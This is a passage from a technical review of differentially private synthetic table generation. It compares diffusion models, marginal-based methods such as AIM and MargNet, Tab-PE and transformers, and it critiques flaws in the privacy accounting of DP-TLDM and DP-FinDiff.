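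and every other category has probability (1 − ᾱₖ)/c. At ᾱ = 0.64 with four diagnoses, the true one remains 73% of the time and each of the others appears 9% of the time. A single network receives the whole noisy row and predicts the Gaussian noise in the numerical columns and the original category in the others. Its loss is the squared error for the numbers plus the average, over the categorical columns, of a divergence between predicted and true probabilities.

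Without differential privacy, TabDDPM produces very good synthetic tables, but they can reveal which records it was trained on. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models* (Zhu, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) compared it with four other generators on four datasets. TabDDPM had the best overall quality, but on the two largest datasets, an attacker who saw only the synthetic table could tell whether a record was in the training data with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

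One-hot columns increase the total noise that DP-SGD adds because they enlarge the network. One-hot encoding turns the 11 columns of a table of payments by the city of Philadelphia into 2,115 inputs. With two hidden layers of 512 units, the network then has about 2.4 million weights, compared with about 285,000 if each column took up only two inputs. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise vector's length is about 1,560 in the large network and 530 in the small one, while a record's clipped gradient has a length of at most 1 in both. Many of the extra weights also belong to rare categories, so they get little signal but as much noise as the other weights.

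Clipping also causes trouble, because no single limit suits both low and high noise levels. Sattarov, Schreyer and Borth (2025) found in *Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models for Mixed-Type Tabular Data Generation* that gradients shrink as the noise level rises. If a gradient has length 5 at a low noise level and 0.2 at a high one, a clipping limit of 1 cuts the first to a fifth of its length and leaves the second tiny compared with the privacy noise.

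### DP-TLDM: noise in the autoencoder only

In DP-TLDM, Zhu and colleagues add an autoencoder so that the diffusion model doesn't take one-hot inputs. Its encoder network compresses each row into a short vector of numbers, called a code, and its decoder network turns codes back into rows. Training has two stages.

1. In each step, the software averages the gradients over a batch, separately for the encoder and the decoder. It clips each average and adds Gaussian noise to it. This continues until the privacy budget runs out.
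2. The finished encoder converts all the real rows into codes. An ordinary diffusion model then trains on these codes, with no clipping and no privacy noise.

To generate a row, the diffusion model produces a new code and the decoder translates it.

Zhu and colleagues state their guarantee as a "separation" of 0.1 instead of an epsilon. That corresponds to a single Gaussian step with a noise multiplier of about 2.8, or an epsilon of about 1.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. In the table, resemblance is a score out of 100 for how well the columns and their correlations match the real data. Utility compares prediction models trained on synthetic rows with models trained on real ones. Each pair of figures gives the result without privacy noise, then with it.

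| Dataset | Rows | Resemblance | Utility | Accuracy of the best membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 5,000 | 96 → 63 | 100 → 63 | 71% → 53% |
| Housing | 20,640 | 98 → 86 | 85 → 30 | 99% → 55% |
| Adult (census) | 48,842 | 95 → 77 | 100 → 58 | 90% → 57% |
| Cardio (heart disease) | 70,000 | 100 → 86 | 100 → 91 | 99% → 58% |

Private versions of TabDDPM and of CTGAN, an older neural generator, did much worse, with resemblance scores between 37 and 53.

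However, the guarantee does not cover the finished generator. The second stage encodes every real row, so it uses the private data again and does not qualify as post-processing, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it does and therefore adds no privacy loss. An encoder that simply doubles each number is perfectly private because it learns nothing from the data, but halving its codes recovers the real rows. A diffusion model trained on those codes without privacy noise can memorise them as easily as it could memorise the rows. The encoder in DP-TLDM adds some randomness to the codes, but the analysis does not limit how much information about the rows they retain. *FERMI* (2026) describes a membership attack that can target this kind of model. Against TabSyn, a non-private generator that also runs diffusion on codes, the attack tests how well the model denoises a record's code at seven noise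 levels.

DPGEN, an earlier method for images, had a similar flaw. It was presented as differentially private, but Dockhorn and colleagues proved that it violates differential privacy at every epsilon. DPGEN randomly replaces a training image with another from the private dataset, so anyone who sees the result knows that image was in the dataset. The privacy analysis also left out the noisy copies of private images used to train DPGEN's network.

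DP-TLDM adds too little noise even in its first stage, when it trains the autoencoder. It clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, which is faster but lets one extreme record reverse the result. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, and in a batch of 100, 99 records have a gradient of 5 and one has −1,000. The average is about −5, which is clipped to −1. Without the extreme record, the average would be about 5, which would be clipped to 1. The clipped average can therefore change by twice the limit, but Zhu and colleagues set the noise as if it could change by at most the limit. Clipping the encoder and decoder separately increases the possible change by a further factor of √2. Correcting for both raises epsilon for the autoencoder alone from about 1.4 to at least 4.4.

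Clipping the average gradient also removes the main advantage of large batches, which is that the noise in the average shrinks as the batch grows. In a batch of 100, the noise is 100 times as large as with per-example clipping at the same limit. Zhu and colleagues clipped the average for all three generators to make the comparison fair. But the private TabDDPM had to learn its whole diffusion model under that noise, while DP-TLDM's diffusion model was trained without any. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well TabDDPM would do with standard DP-SGD.

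The attacks became much weaker, and a noisy encoder may well blur individual rows. If the separation of 0.1 applied to the whole generator, no attacker could exceed 57.1% accuracy. The best attack on Cardio reached 57.6%, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. So DP-TLDM may be fairly private in practice, but it has no valid epsilon. The fix is to train the diffusion model with DP-SGD as well and add up the privacy losses from both stages. If each stage leaked as much as one Gaussian step with a multiplier of 4, the two together would match the 2.8 that Zhu and colleagues aimed for. These results don't show how much quality would survive.

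### DP-FinDiff: embeddings and per-example clipping

Private diffusion for tables began with a single-stage model, TableDiffusion, which Gianluca Truda's *Generating tabular datasets under differential privacy* introduced in 2023. *Federated Diffusion Modeling with Differential Privacy for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) extended the idea to organisations that train a model together without pooling their data. DP-FinDiff, by Sattarov and colleagues, also trains the diffusion model itself with DP-SGD, so its guarantee doesn't depend on a post-processing argument.

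DP-FinDiff represents every column, numerical or categorical, by two numbers, called an embedding, so the payments table needs 22 inputs instead of 2,115. The model adds Gaussian noise to all the inputs, and a network with two layers of 512 units learns to predict that noise. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a length of 1. After generation, the software converts each pair of numbers for a categorical column into the category with the nearest embedding.

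Sattarov and colleagues also changed the training in two ways. One was to sum the squared errors over a record's inputs instead of averaging them. They argue that averaging lets a few outliers dominate a gradient's length, which makes the lengths more uneven and clipping more harmful. But compared with summing, averaging only divides every gradient by the same number, which changes neither its direction nor the relative unevenness of the lengths. With 26 inputs, summing makes each gradient 26 times as long, which has nearly the same effect as lowering the clipping limit from 1 to 1/26. That can help if most gradients were well below the limit, but it isn't the mechanism the paper describes.

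The other change is in how the noise level is chosen. DP-FinDiff has 500 levels and picks level k with probability proportional to k^a, where a falls gradually from 3 to −1. At the start, 94% of the draws come from the noisier half. By the end, about two thirds come from the 50 least noisy levels. The model therefore learns the rough shape of the data first and the details later. This schedule adds no privacy loss if the developer fixes it in advance.

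Researchers disagree about which noise levels matter most in training. Dockhorn and colleagues found that strong privacy calls for more training at high noise levels. At epsilon 0.2, changing the noise levels in an otherwise similar set-up raised accuracy on digits from 49% to 84%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues favoured the middle levels, which makes sense because their model had already learned from public photographs how to handle nearly clean and nearly pure-noise images.

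Sattarov and colleagues tested DP-FinDiff on five datasets with a delta of 10⁻⁵. They trained five kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows and measured their average area under the curve (AUC) on real rows. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Rows | One-hot inputs | Embedded inputs | AUC at epsilon 0.2 | At 1 | At 10 |
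|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 30,000 | 144 | 44 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 274 | 26 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Marketing | 45,211 | 129 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Payments | 100,000 | 2,115 | 22 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 101,767 | 2,438 | 96 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

These are respectable scores for such small epsilons, except on Diabetes. DP-TabDDPM, the private version of TabDDPM, scored barely above chance at epsilon 1. The two changes to the training explain little of DP-FinDiff's lead over DP-TabDDPM, which averaged 33%, because together they improved utility by only 2.2% on average. The embeddings are the obvious explanation for the rest, but the experiment that tested the two changes didn't measure their contribution, because its base model already had embeddings. One-hot encoding can't be the whole problem, because DP-TVAE, a private autoencoder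 that uses it, beat DP-FinDiff at epsilon 10 on Adult (0.83 against 0.79) and on Payments (0.82 against 0.80).

DP-FinDiff might do better with larger batches. It was trained for 1,000 epochs with batches of 128, which is about 254,000 steps on Adult. At epsilon 1, this requires a noise multiplier of roughly 7 and gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.06. The noise in each average gradient then has a norm about 30 times the clipping limit, although much of it cancels out over so many steps. Dockhorn and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for digits, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used batches of up to 32,768.

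The stated epsilon also leaves out some uses of the data. The software scales each numerical column by its mean and standard deviation, and the researchers chose settings such as the range of a by comparing results on the same datasets. They report no privacy budget for either, although these leaks are probably small compared with the one in DP-TLDM.

*DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) also addresses uneven gradients, in private diffusion models trained on time series. Its models fill in missing values from the known ones, and this conditioning can produce a few extremely large gradients, which clipping then distorts. One of its datasets consists of 23,136 hourly records from a single household's electricity meter, so a guarantee for single records would not hide that household's habits. Each step of private training took 1.68 times as long as a step of ordinary training, and the method for limiting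 the gradients added almost no time.

### How private is diffusion without added noise?

*On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (Wei, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) analyses whether the randomness in diffusion protects the training data by itself, in models of categorical data trained without DP-SGD. It mostly uses per-instance differential privacy, which *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) defines by the same inequality as ordinary DP, but for one particular record in one particular dataset. A per-instance bound gives ordinary DP only when it is taken at its worst case over all datasets and records.

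For a model that trains on s records and releases m synthetic ones, they prove a guarantee with a delta of the order of

$$\frac{m}{s\,\varepsilon\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}$$

leaving out factors that depend on the data. With 10,000 training records, 100 synthetic ones and epsilon 1, this is about 0.016, though delta should be below 0.0001 for a dataset of that size. For a synthetic table as large as the original, it exceeds 1, so the guarantee is empty. Wei and colleagues themselves compare this protection to that of publishing randomly chosen real rows.

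A tighter analysis would not improve the guarantee much, because Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound on delta for m = 1. For example, a table might have two yes/no columns in which almost everyone answers no twice and two people answer yes twice. A perfectly trained model generates the rare row about twice as often as it would if one of those two people were absent. A small epsilon doesn't allow a factor of 2, so delta has to account for the rest. For one noise schedule, they show that delta must be at least 1/(6s) when epsilon is 0.04.

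The weakness arises because a perfect denoiser reproduces the distribution of its training records, including the rare ones. Most of the leak occurs in the last few steps of generation, when so little noise remains that the model is close to settling on a particular record. Stopping earlier would make delta shrink in proportion to 1/s² instead of 1/s, but would leave the rows noisy. The theorem also assumes nearly perfect training, and any shortfall adds to delta. It covers only the released rows, not the weights, so the privacy loss grows with every new row, unlike with DP-SGD.

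In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) also seek privacy in the generation process, but they do so by changing the model. Nobody can calculate how much one training record affects a neural network's output, so they replace the network for part of the process with a formula that needs no training. At each step, the formula adds up the private training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the current noisy image. It clips each image's contribution, and the random noise that the sampler already adds serves as privacy noise. Here too, the last steps leak most, so the formula handles only the early and middle steps. A network trained on public data handles the rest, which causes no further privacy loss.

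A test on CIFAR-10 measured how well the formula imitates a neural network. Replacing the network with the formula in the middle steps changed the final image less than fresh random noise in the same steps did (0.077 against 0.100 on a scale of visual difference). In the last steps, the replacement changed the image nine times as much as fresh noise did. The privacy guarantee holds only for the formula, so how much privacy is lost by sampling from a network trained without noise on private data remains an open problem.

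## How do private neural generators compare with statistical methods on tables?

On tables, statistical methods have usually outperformed private neural networks. These older methods publish noisy counts from the private table and build synthetic rows that agree with those counts. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight private generators on five datasets. Two statistical methods, AIM and PrivMRF, produced the most useful data, while DP-TabDDPM, which is TabDDPM trained with DP-SGD, produced data that was almost useless. Two newer methods that don't use DP-SGD, MargNet and Tab-PE, beat AIM on particular kinds of table.

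### Marginals

A marginal is a table of counts for each combination of values in a few columns. If a survey has 20 levels of education and 5 income bands, the marginal of education and income has 100 cells. Each person falls into one cell, so adding or removing a person changes a single count by 1, however many cells the marginal has. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every cell therefore uses ρ = 1/(2s²) of the privacy budget, the same as one full-batch DP-SGD step with noise multiplier s.

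By the conversion given earlier, an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ allows a total ρ of about 0.021. If a single marginal used all of it, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of 4.9. If 50 marginals shared it equally, the standard deviation would be about 35. In a survey of 55,000 people, an error of 35 hardly matters for a cell of 5,000 people, but it hides a cell of 20.

### How AIM works

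AIM spends its privacy budget on a few marginals, which it chooses one at a time.

1. It measures the marginal of every single column with noise and fits a first model.
2. It checks the model against the private table on many candidate marginals and privately chooses one that the model gets badly wrong.
3. It measures that marginal with Gaussian noise.
4. It refits the model to all the noisy marginals collected so far.
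5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then samples synthetic rows from the model.

The choice in step 2 depends on the private data, so it needs its own protection. AIM gives each candidate a score. Chen, Gong and Wang, who use the same kind of score in MargNet, write it (apart from a weight that they set to 1) as

$$q = \|\hat M - M\|_1 - \frac{n}{\sqrt{\pi\rho_m}}$$

Here M holds the true counts, M̂ the model's counts, n is the number of cells and ρₘ is the budget for measuring the marginal. The first term is the model's total error over all cells, and the second is the total error expected from the noise. AIM then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(ηq/2). One person can change q by at most 1, so this choice uses ρ = η²/8 of the privacy budget. A larger η makes the best candidate more likely to be picked but uses more of the budget.

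The penalty for noise strongly affects which marginals are worth measuring. Noise with a standard deviation of 35 has an average size of about 28, so a marginal with 100 cells has an expected total noise of 2,800. If the model's counts are off by 6,000 in total, measuring that marginal is worthwhile. Two columns with 100 values each have 10,000 cells and an expected total noise of 280,000. With 55,000 people, the model's counts can't be off by more than 110,000 in total, so at this noise level the measurement would add more error than it could remove.

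The model in step 4 is a probabilistic graphical model, which fills the gaps between measured marginals by assuming independence. Suppose AIM has measured age with education and education with income, but not age with income. The model then assumes that among people with the same education, age and income are unrelated:

$$\Pr(\text{age, education, income}) = \Pr(\text{age, education}) \times \Pr(\text{income} \mid \text{education})$$

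To generate a row, the software draws an age and an education level from the first distribution, then an income from the second. This gives an estimate of how income varies with age without any further privacy loss. The estimate will be wrong if older graduates earn more than younger ones.

### Why counts cost less privacy than gradients

AIM uses the private table only to choose and measure marginals. Fitting the model to those measurements is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget, however many steps it takes. With DP-SGD, every training step uses some of the budget. In the benchmark, DP-TabDDPM made 50 passes over the 55,320 rows of ACSincome, a census dataset, in batches of 512, which is about 5,400 noisy gradients. AIM runs at most 16 rounds per column, or 160 for that table's ten columns.

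Noisy counts also stay useful for longer than noisy gradients. A gradient describes how to improve the network at its current weights, so it goes out of date as the weights change. A count of graduates in the top income band still describes the table after the model changes, so every later refit can use it. Counting also adds noise to fewer numbers. DP-SGD adds it to the gradient for every weight in the network, often hundreds of thousands of values, while a small marginal has perhaps 100 cells.

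AIM's drawback is that it learns only what its marginals contain. Neural generators train on gradients computed from whole records, which can in principle carry information about relationships among any number of columns.

### The 2025 benchmark

Chen and colleagues ran each method five times at epsilons of 0.2, 1 and 5, with a delta of 10⁻⁵. They trained four kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows, tested them on real rows and averaged their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, with a maximum of 1. They also measured the error in two-column marginals as total variation distance, the share of rows that would have to move to another cell for the synthetic and real marginals to match.

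The table gives results at epsilon 1, with F1 first and the two-column error in brackets. GEM is a neural network trained to match noisy answers to questions about marginals.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | AIM | GEM | DP-TabDDPM | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSincome | 55,320 | 10 | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.28) | 0.41 (0.77) | 0.79 (0.05) |
| ACSemploy | 37,881 | 17 | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.70 (0.08) | 0.42 (0.51) | 0.81 (0.02) |
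| Bank | 45,211 | 16 | 0.71 (0.09) | 0.56 (0.21) | 0.47 (0.78) | 0.76 (0.03) |
| Higgs-small | 98,049 | 28 | 0.64 (0.17) | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.35 (0.81) | 0.72 (0.12) |
| Loan | 134,658 | 42 | 0.52 (0.32) | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.24 (0.95) | 0.54 (0.10) |

Real data has a small error too, because the training and test rows differ by chance. On the two census datasets, AIM comes within 0.01 of real data on both measures. On Loan, its F1 nearly matches that of real data, but its two-column error is three times that of real data. A good classifier score therefore doesn't guarantee that other analyses of the synthetic table will be accurate.

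Statistical methods can also perform poorly. PrivSyn, which adjusts synthetic rows to fit one marginal after another, had a fairly low two-column error on ACSincome (0.12) but an F1 of only 0.39. Chen and colleagues think that fitting the marginals separately loses the overall pattern.

AIM is also slow, and gets slower as epsilon rises because a larger privacy budget lets it measure more marginals. On ACSincome it took 6 minutes at epsilon 1 and 127 minutes at epsilon 5, and on Loan at epsilon 5 it took almost 11 hours. PrivMRF starts from a carefully chosen set of marginals and needs fewer rounds. It nearly matched AIM's F1 at epsilons 1 and 5, and never took more than 14 minutes.

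### Why did DP-TabDDPM fail?

Classifiers trained on DP-TabDDPM's rows had an F1 on ACSincome of 0.41 at epsilon 0.2, 0.41 at epsilon 1 and 0.39 at epsilon 5. A larger epsilon means less noise, but these flat scores don't rule out noise as the problem, because they were about as low as they could go. On Bank, the classifiers were right 88% of the time and had an F1 of 0.47 at every epsilon, which is what a classifier would score by giving every customer the same answer. Across the four datasets with two classes, the AUC stayed between 0.45 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

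In a second test, Chen, Gong and Wang ran DP-TabDDPM on the Adult census data at epsilons up to 10. The two-column error fell from 0.89 at epsilon 0.2 to 0.38 at epsilon 1, but only to 0.32 at epsilon 10. Reducing the noise helped up to a point, after which something else limited the model.

Chen and colleagues found that the training loss did not converge well under DP-SGD on Bank at epsilon 1. They note that diffusion models generate good images under DP-SGD, and suggest that tables are a poor fit because they are sensitive to exact values and to the overall distribution of records. DP-FinDiff is also a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, and its AUC of 0.77 on Adult at epsilon 1 is evidence against the stronger claim that such models always do poorly on tables.

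Differences in settings may explain more. DP-TabDDPM used batches of 512 to 1,024 and trained for 50 to 100 epochs. For ACSincome at epsilon 1, I estimate that this requires a noise multiplier of roughly 3, which gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.006. DP-FinDiff's ratio on Adult was ten times as high, so the gradient at each step was much less noisy for DP-TabDDPM. But DP-FinDiff took nearly 50 times as many steps and used embeddings instead of one-hot inputs. The listed settings for DP-TabDDPM also don't include averaging each record's loss over several noise levels, which helped a lot with images.

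Clipping is another possible cause, because it distorts gradients just as much at epsilon 10 as at epsilon 1. A run with clipping but no noise would show how much harm clipping does, but neither paper reports one.

Better tuning would probably raise DP-TabDDPM's very low scores, but I doubt it would close the gap to AIM. DP-FinDiff's Marketing dataset has 45,211 rows, as Bank does, and appears to be the same data. At epsilon 1, DP-FinDiff's AUC there was 0.80, while AIM's on Bank was 0.89. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough. Another private diffusion model did badly even with a generous budget. *SurvDiff* (2025) generates patient survival records, and it tested its private version by training models on the output and scoring how well they ranked patients by survival. At epsilon 8 it scored 0.51, against 0.49 for a private generative adversarial network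 (GAN), an older kind of neural generator. Both results are within one standard deviation of 0.5, the score for guessing, although the paper presents this as a success.

One experiment in the benchmark suggests that private neural generators perform poorly more because of DP-SGD than because they use neural networks. Chen and colleagues gave the same noisy marginals to a graphical model and to a neural network. At epsilon 1, the network scored a higher F1 on ACSincome (0.77 against 0.64), while the graphical model scored higher on ACSemploy (0.80 against 0.70). The graphical model couldn't run on the three larger datasets because there were too many marginals.

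### MargNet: a neural network trained on noisy marginals

MargNet follows AIM's loop of choosing, measuring and refitting, but replaces the graphical model with a neural network. In each round, it uses 10% of the privacy budget to choose a pair of columns and 90% to measure it.

The network turns random numbers into a batch of "soft" rows, which contain a probability for each category instead of a single value. If a soft row gives "employed" a probability of 0.9 and "graduate" a probability of 0.2, it adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the cell for employed graduates. Averaging over the batch and scaling up gives the network's marginal. The loss is the squared difference between this marginal and the noisy counts, with more weight on the more accurate measurements. Training is post-processing, as in AIM, so it needs no clipping or further noise.

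Chen, Gong and Wang compared MargNet with AIM on ordinary tables and on simulated ones in which every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the error in two-column marginals.

| Dataset | Columns | Epsilon | AIM | MargNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Adult | 15 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Simulated | 10 | 10 | 0.233 | 0.224 |
| Simulated | 30 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
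| Simulated | 30 | 10 | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| Simulated | 50 | 10 | 0.163 | 0.121 |

AIM, a statistical method, outperforms the neural generator MargNet on the Adult dataset, but its lead shrinks as epsilon rises. MargNet does better on the simulated tables, and its lead grows with the number of columns. When the researchers varied the correlation in the 30-column table at epsilon 10, a noticeable gap between the two methods opened at a correlation of about 0.3.

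### Why dense correlations defeat AIM

The reason is that a graphical model has to store a full joint distribution for each of its cliques, which are overlapping groups of columns. In the earlier example, the cliques are age with education and education with income. If AIM also measures age with income, the model can no longer treat any two of the columns as independent given the third, so it needs one distribution over all three. With 100 possible values per column, the largest clique grows from 10,000 cells to a million.

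Chen, Gong and Wang illustrate this with a six-column table. When only seven pairs of columns matter, the cliques have at most three columns and a million cells. A few more strong correlations produce a five-column clique with 10 billion cells, which takes 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per cell. On the Adult dataset, a graphical model would need more than a terabyte of memory to fit every pair, while a neural network needs 206 megabytes.

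AIM avoids this by skipping marginals that would make the model too big. On the 30-column table at epsilon 10, it left about 80% of the column pairs unmeasured and had to infer them from independence assumptions, which fail when every column is correlated with every other. MargNet measured all the pairs.

The graphical model is still more accurate than the network where it can be used. When both models received the same randomly chosen pairs, the graphical model reproduced them better on all three datasets tested. It also inferred the unmeasured pairs better on Adult, but worse on the two simulated tables.

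The evidence for MargNet is weaker on real data. The study's only densely correlated real dataset is PAMAP2, which has 39 columns of body-sensor readings. MargNet beat AIM there at epsilons of 5 and above, but its lead on questions about four columns at once was small (an error of 0.0022 against 0.0025 at epsilon 10). The privacy unit was a single moment's readings, so the guarantee doesn't protect a person's full set of readings.

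DP-CTGAN, a GAN trained with DP-SGD, also did better than MargNet on PAMAP2 at epsilon 0.2, a rare result for DP-SGD. Its two-column error was 0.46, compared with 0.54 for MargNet, even though the researchers had changed how MargNet binned the numbers to suit such a small privacy budget. On the simulated tables, the same change put MargNet well ahead of DP-CTGAN.

### Tab-PE: synthetic rows by private voting

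MargNet still learns from pairs of columns. Its simulated tables come from a Gaussian distribution, whose pairwise correlations fully describe how its columns are related, so these tables can't test whether MargNet would capture a pattern that involves many columns at once. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) presents Tab-PE, which is designed for such patterns. Tab-PE trains no neural network and adapts Private Evolution, a method first developed for images and text.

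Tab-PE handles each class of record separately and normally runs for 15 rounds.

1. The software creates random rows from the permitted values of each column.
2. Each private record votes for the synthetic row nearest to it. The distance depends on how many categories differ and how far apart the numbers are.
3. The software adds Gaussian noise to every row's vote count.
4. In the first five rounds, it draws rows at random in proportion to their noisy votes, so a popular row can be drawn several times. In later rounds, it keeps the rows with the most votes.
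5. It makes slightly altered copies of the surviving rows, changing some categories and shifting the numbers, and returns to step 2. The changes get smaller from round to round.

Each private record adds one vote per round, changing one count by 1, so each round uses the same privacy budget as measuring one marginal. Voting is based on comparisons of whole records, so the method can pick up patterns across many columns without listing them.

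The votes are very noisy. At epsilon 1, the exact Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14 on every count. In the Artificial Characters test dataset, about 7,150 private records vote on 1,000 synthetic rows in the early rounds and 4,000 in the later ones, so the average row gets about seven votes early on and fewer than two later. Longer lists of candidates would spread the votes even more thinly, which helps explain why Tab-PE worked best at epsilon 1 when the synthetic table was only 10% to 20% as large as the private one.

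### The parity test

Tran and colleagues built a stress test in which each feature is a random number between −10 and 10, and the label is 1 if an odd number of features are positive. Changing the sign of any one feature flips the label. A marginal that leaves out even one feature therefore shows no connection between the others and the label, so measuring pairs or triples of columns doesn't reveal how the label depends on the features.

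With five features at epsilon 1, classifiers trained on data from AIM and the other marginal methods did no better than guessing, although the researchers had allowed marginals over all six columns. Classifiers trained on Tab-PE data had an AUC of 0.8.

This is a failure of the existing methods more than of marginals as such. With ten bins per feature, the six-column marginal has 200,000 cells, most of them empty. If the software split every feature at zero instead, the marginal would have only 64 cells. Half would be empty and the rest would hold about 1,100 training records each, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 would be harmless. But the smaller marginals don't show where to split the features or which columns belong together.

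Real tables are less extreme. The next table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on synthetic data at epsilon 1. In the simulated dataset, a random neural network determines the labels.

| Dataset | Real data | AIM | Best other marginal method | Tab-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Characters | 80.8% | 23.2% | 40.4% | 49.4% |
| Person Activity | 78.0% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| Simulated | 96.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 89.4% |
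| Adult | 84.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 82.2% |

Tran and colleagues summarise their results as an accuracy gain for Tab-PE of up to 10% over AIM, which they describe as the best baseline. On Artificial Characters, Tab-PE leads AIM by 26 points and PrivGSD, the best baseline on that dataset, by 9, but it remains more than 30 points below real data. On the other datasets in the table, it is about 4 points ahead or slightly behind. On Adult, its errors in two-column marginals were about two and a half times as large as AIM's, which matters to anyone who wants the synthetic table for ordinary statistics.

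The paper also reports that Tab-PE ran 28 times as fast as AIM on the simulated dataset at epsilon 1. It ran 10 times as fast as PrivMRF, which had nearly the same accuracy as AIM on that dataset. Tab-PE needs no graphics processor.

DP-SGD can evidently learn relationships among hundreds of values when the network's design suits the data, so Tab-PE's success doesn't rule out private neural networks for complex patterns. In another test at epsilon 1, Tran and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 196 pixels and treated each pixel as a column. A classifier trained on Tab-PE's output recognised 54% of real digits, compared with 12% for GEM. The private diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues reached 95.3% on the same digits at the same epsilon. It had a large advantage because its network was designed for images and could use the positions of the pixels, whereas the columns of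 a table have no such natural arrangement for a network to use.

### How the test datasets shaped the consensus

Statistical methods owe their reputation to tests on tables that suit them. Tran and colleagues checked this by training XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, on the real data and varying the depth of the trees. Depth limits how many columns a tree can combine in one decision, from at most two at depth 2 to at most seven at depth 7. On Adult, Bank and the census datasets, the deeper trees typically improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. A generator that preserves only the relationships between two or three columns therefore loses almost nothing on these datasets, and a benchmark built from them can't show what it misses. Chen, Gong and Wang found a similar bias in how strongly the columns depend on each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dependence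 between two columns was 0.03 to 0.05 in Adult, Bank and Loan, compared with 0.17 in their simulated tables.

The newer studies also chose their datasets. Tran and colleagues picked Artificial Characters and Person Activity because deep trees did much better on them than shallow ones. Few real tables have a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of columns, and Chen, Gong and Wang themselves write that most real datasets are sparsely correlated. For an ordinary census extract or customer table, AIM is still the best choice, or PrivMRF if time is short. MargNet is worth trying if epsilon is 5 or higher and the table has 30 or more columns that are nearly all correlated, as in sensor data. Tab-PE suits prediction tasks in which the answer depends on several columns together, if a small synthetic table is enough. Apart from DP-CTGAN's results at very small epsilons, these comparisons give no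 reason to train a table generator with DP-SGD.

Like hyperparameter tuning, working out which case applies adds to the privacy loss unless the developer does it on a similar public table, such as an earlier census release. Tran and colleagues tuned every method on held-out private records and generally did not count this tuning in the epsilon they reported.

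## Can transformers generate private tables?

Transformers can generate tables under differential privacy, and they have beaten older neural generators such as DP-CTGAN in direct comparisons. On ordinary tables, with one row per person, they still trail AIM on most measures. They look more promising when each person has a long history of rows, such as repeated hospital readings, because AIM and similar methods handle such histories badly.

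### Turning a row into tokens

A transformer generates a row as it generates a sentence, one piece at a time. This relies on an identity that holds for any distribution over K columns:

$$\Pr(X_1,\dots,X_K) = \Pr(X_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(X_k \mid X_1,\dots,X_{k-1})$$

For a table of age, education and income, the network draws an age, then an education level given the age, then an income given both. Unlike AIM's graphical model, it doesn't have to assume that any columns are independent.

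Some systems sort numbers into bins and then give every value in every column its own token, so an age of 40 and a 40-hour week are different tokens. Others write each row as text, such as "Age is 20, Education is high school". The text is longer, but a language model can then use what it learned about the words in pretraining.

A network trained with DP-SGD has to learn the format of a row as well as the distribution of the data. The format is the same in every row and usually isn't secret, so learning it from noisy gradients wastes privacy budget. Formatting errors also add up across columns. If each value has a 1% chance of breaking the format, 14% of rows with 15 columns will be unusable.

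One remedy is to set the probability of every invalid token to zero. When a value takes several tokens, the software can store the permitted values in a trie, a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. If the permitted ages run from 17 to 90 and the network has just written a 1, the trie allows only a 7, 8 or 9. Every row is then valid, but if the list of permitted values comes from the private table, the privacy loss from extracting it must be counted against the privacy budget.

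### Transformers trained from scratch

*DP-TBART* (Castellon, Bloniarz and colleagues, 2023) trained a three-layer transformer from random weights, with one token per value and invalid tokens masked out, and tested it on ten datasets at epsilon 1. The table gives averages across the datasets. The detection score is 1 minus the AUC of a classifier trained to tell synthetic rows from real ones, so 0.5 is ideal.

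| Measure | AIM | DP-TBART | DP-CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of numerical columns (best is 1) | 0.886 | 0.847 | 0.591 |
| Match of categorical columns (best is 1) | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.831 |
| Detection score | 0.260 | 0.172 | 0.031 |
| F1 of classifiers trained on synthetic rows | 0.594 | 0.554 | 0.412 |
| R² of regressions trained on synthetic rows | 0.132 | −0.264 | −28,300 |

AIM had the best score on every average. DP-TBART came much closer to AIM than DP-CTGAN did, but DP-TBART's R² was negative, which means the regressions predicted worse than always predicting the mean would have.

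DP-TBART outperformed AIM on data that resembles language. One such dataset contained every 20-character string of correctly matched brackets, with each character as a column. 80% of the strings DP-TBART generated were valid, compared with 52% of AIM's. On 50-character fragments of Wikipedia, DP-TBART's output had a perplexity of 2,945 under the language model GPT-2, compared with 3,948 for AIM's (lower means more predictable text). Without privacy, DP-TBART reached 2,334.

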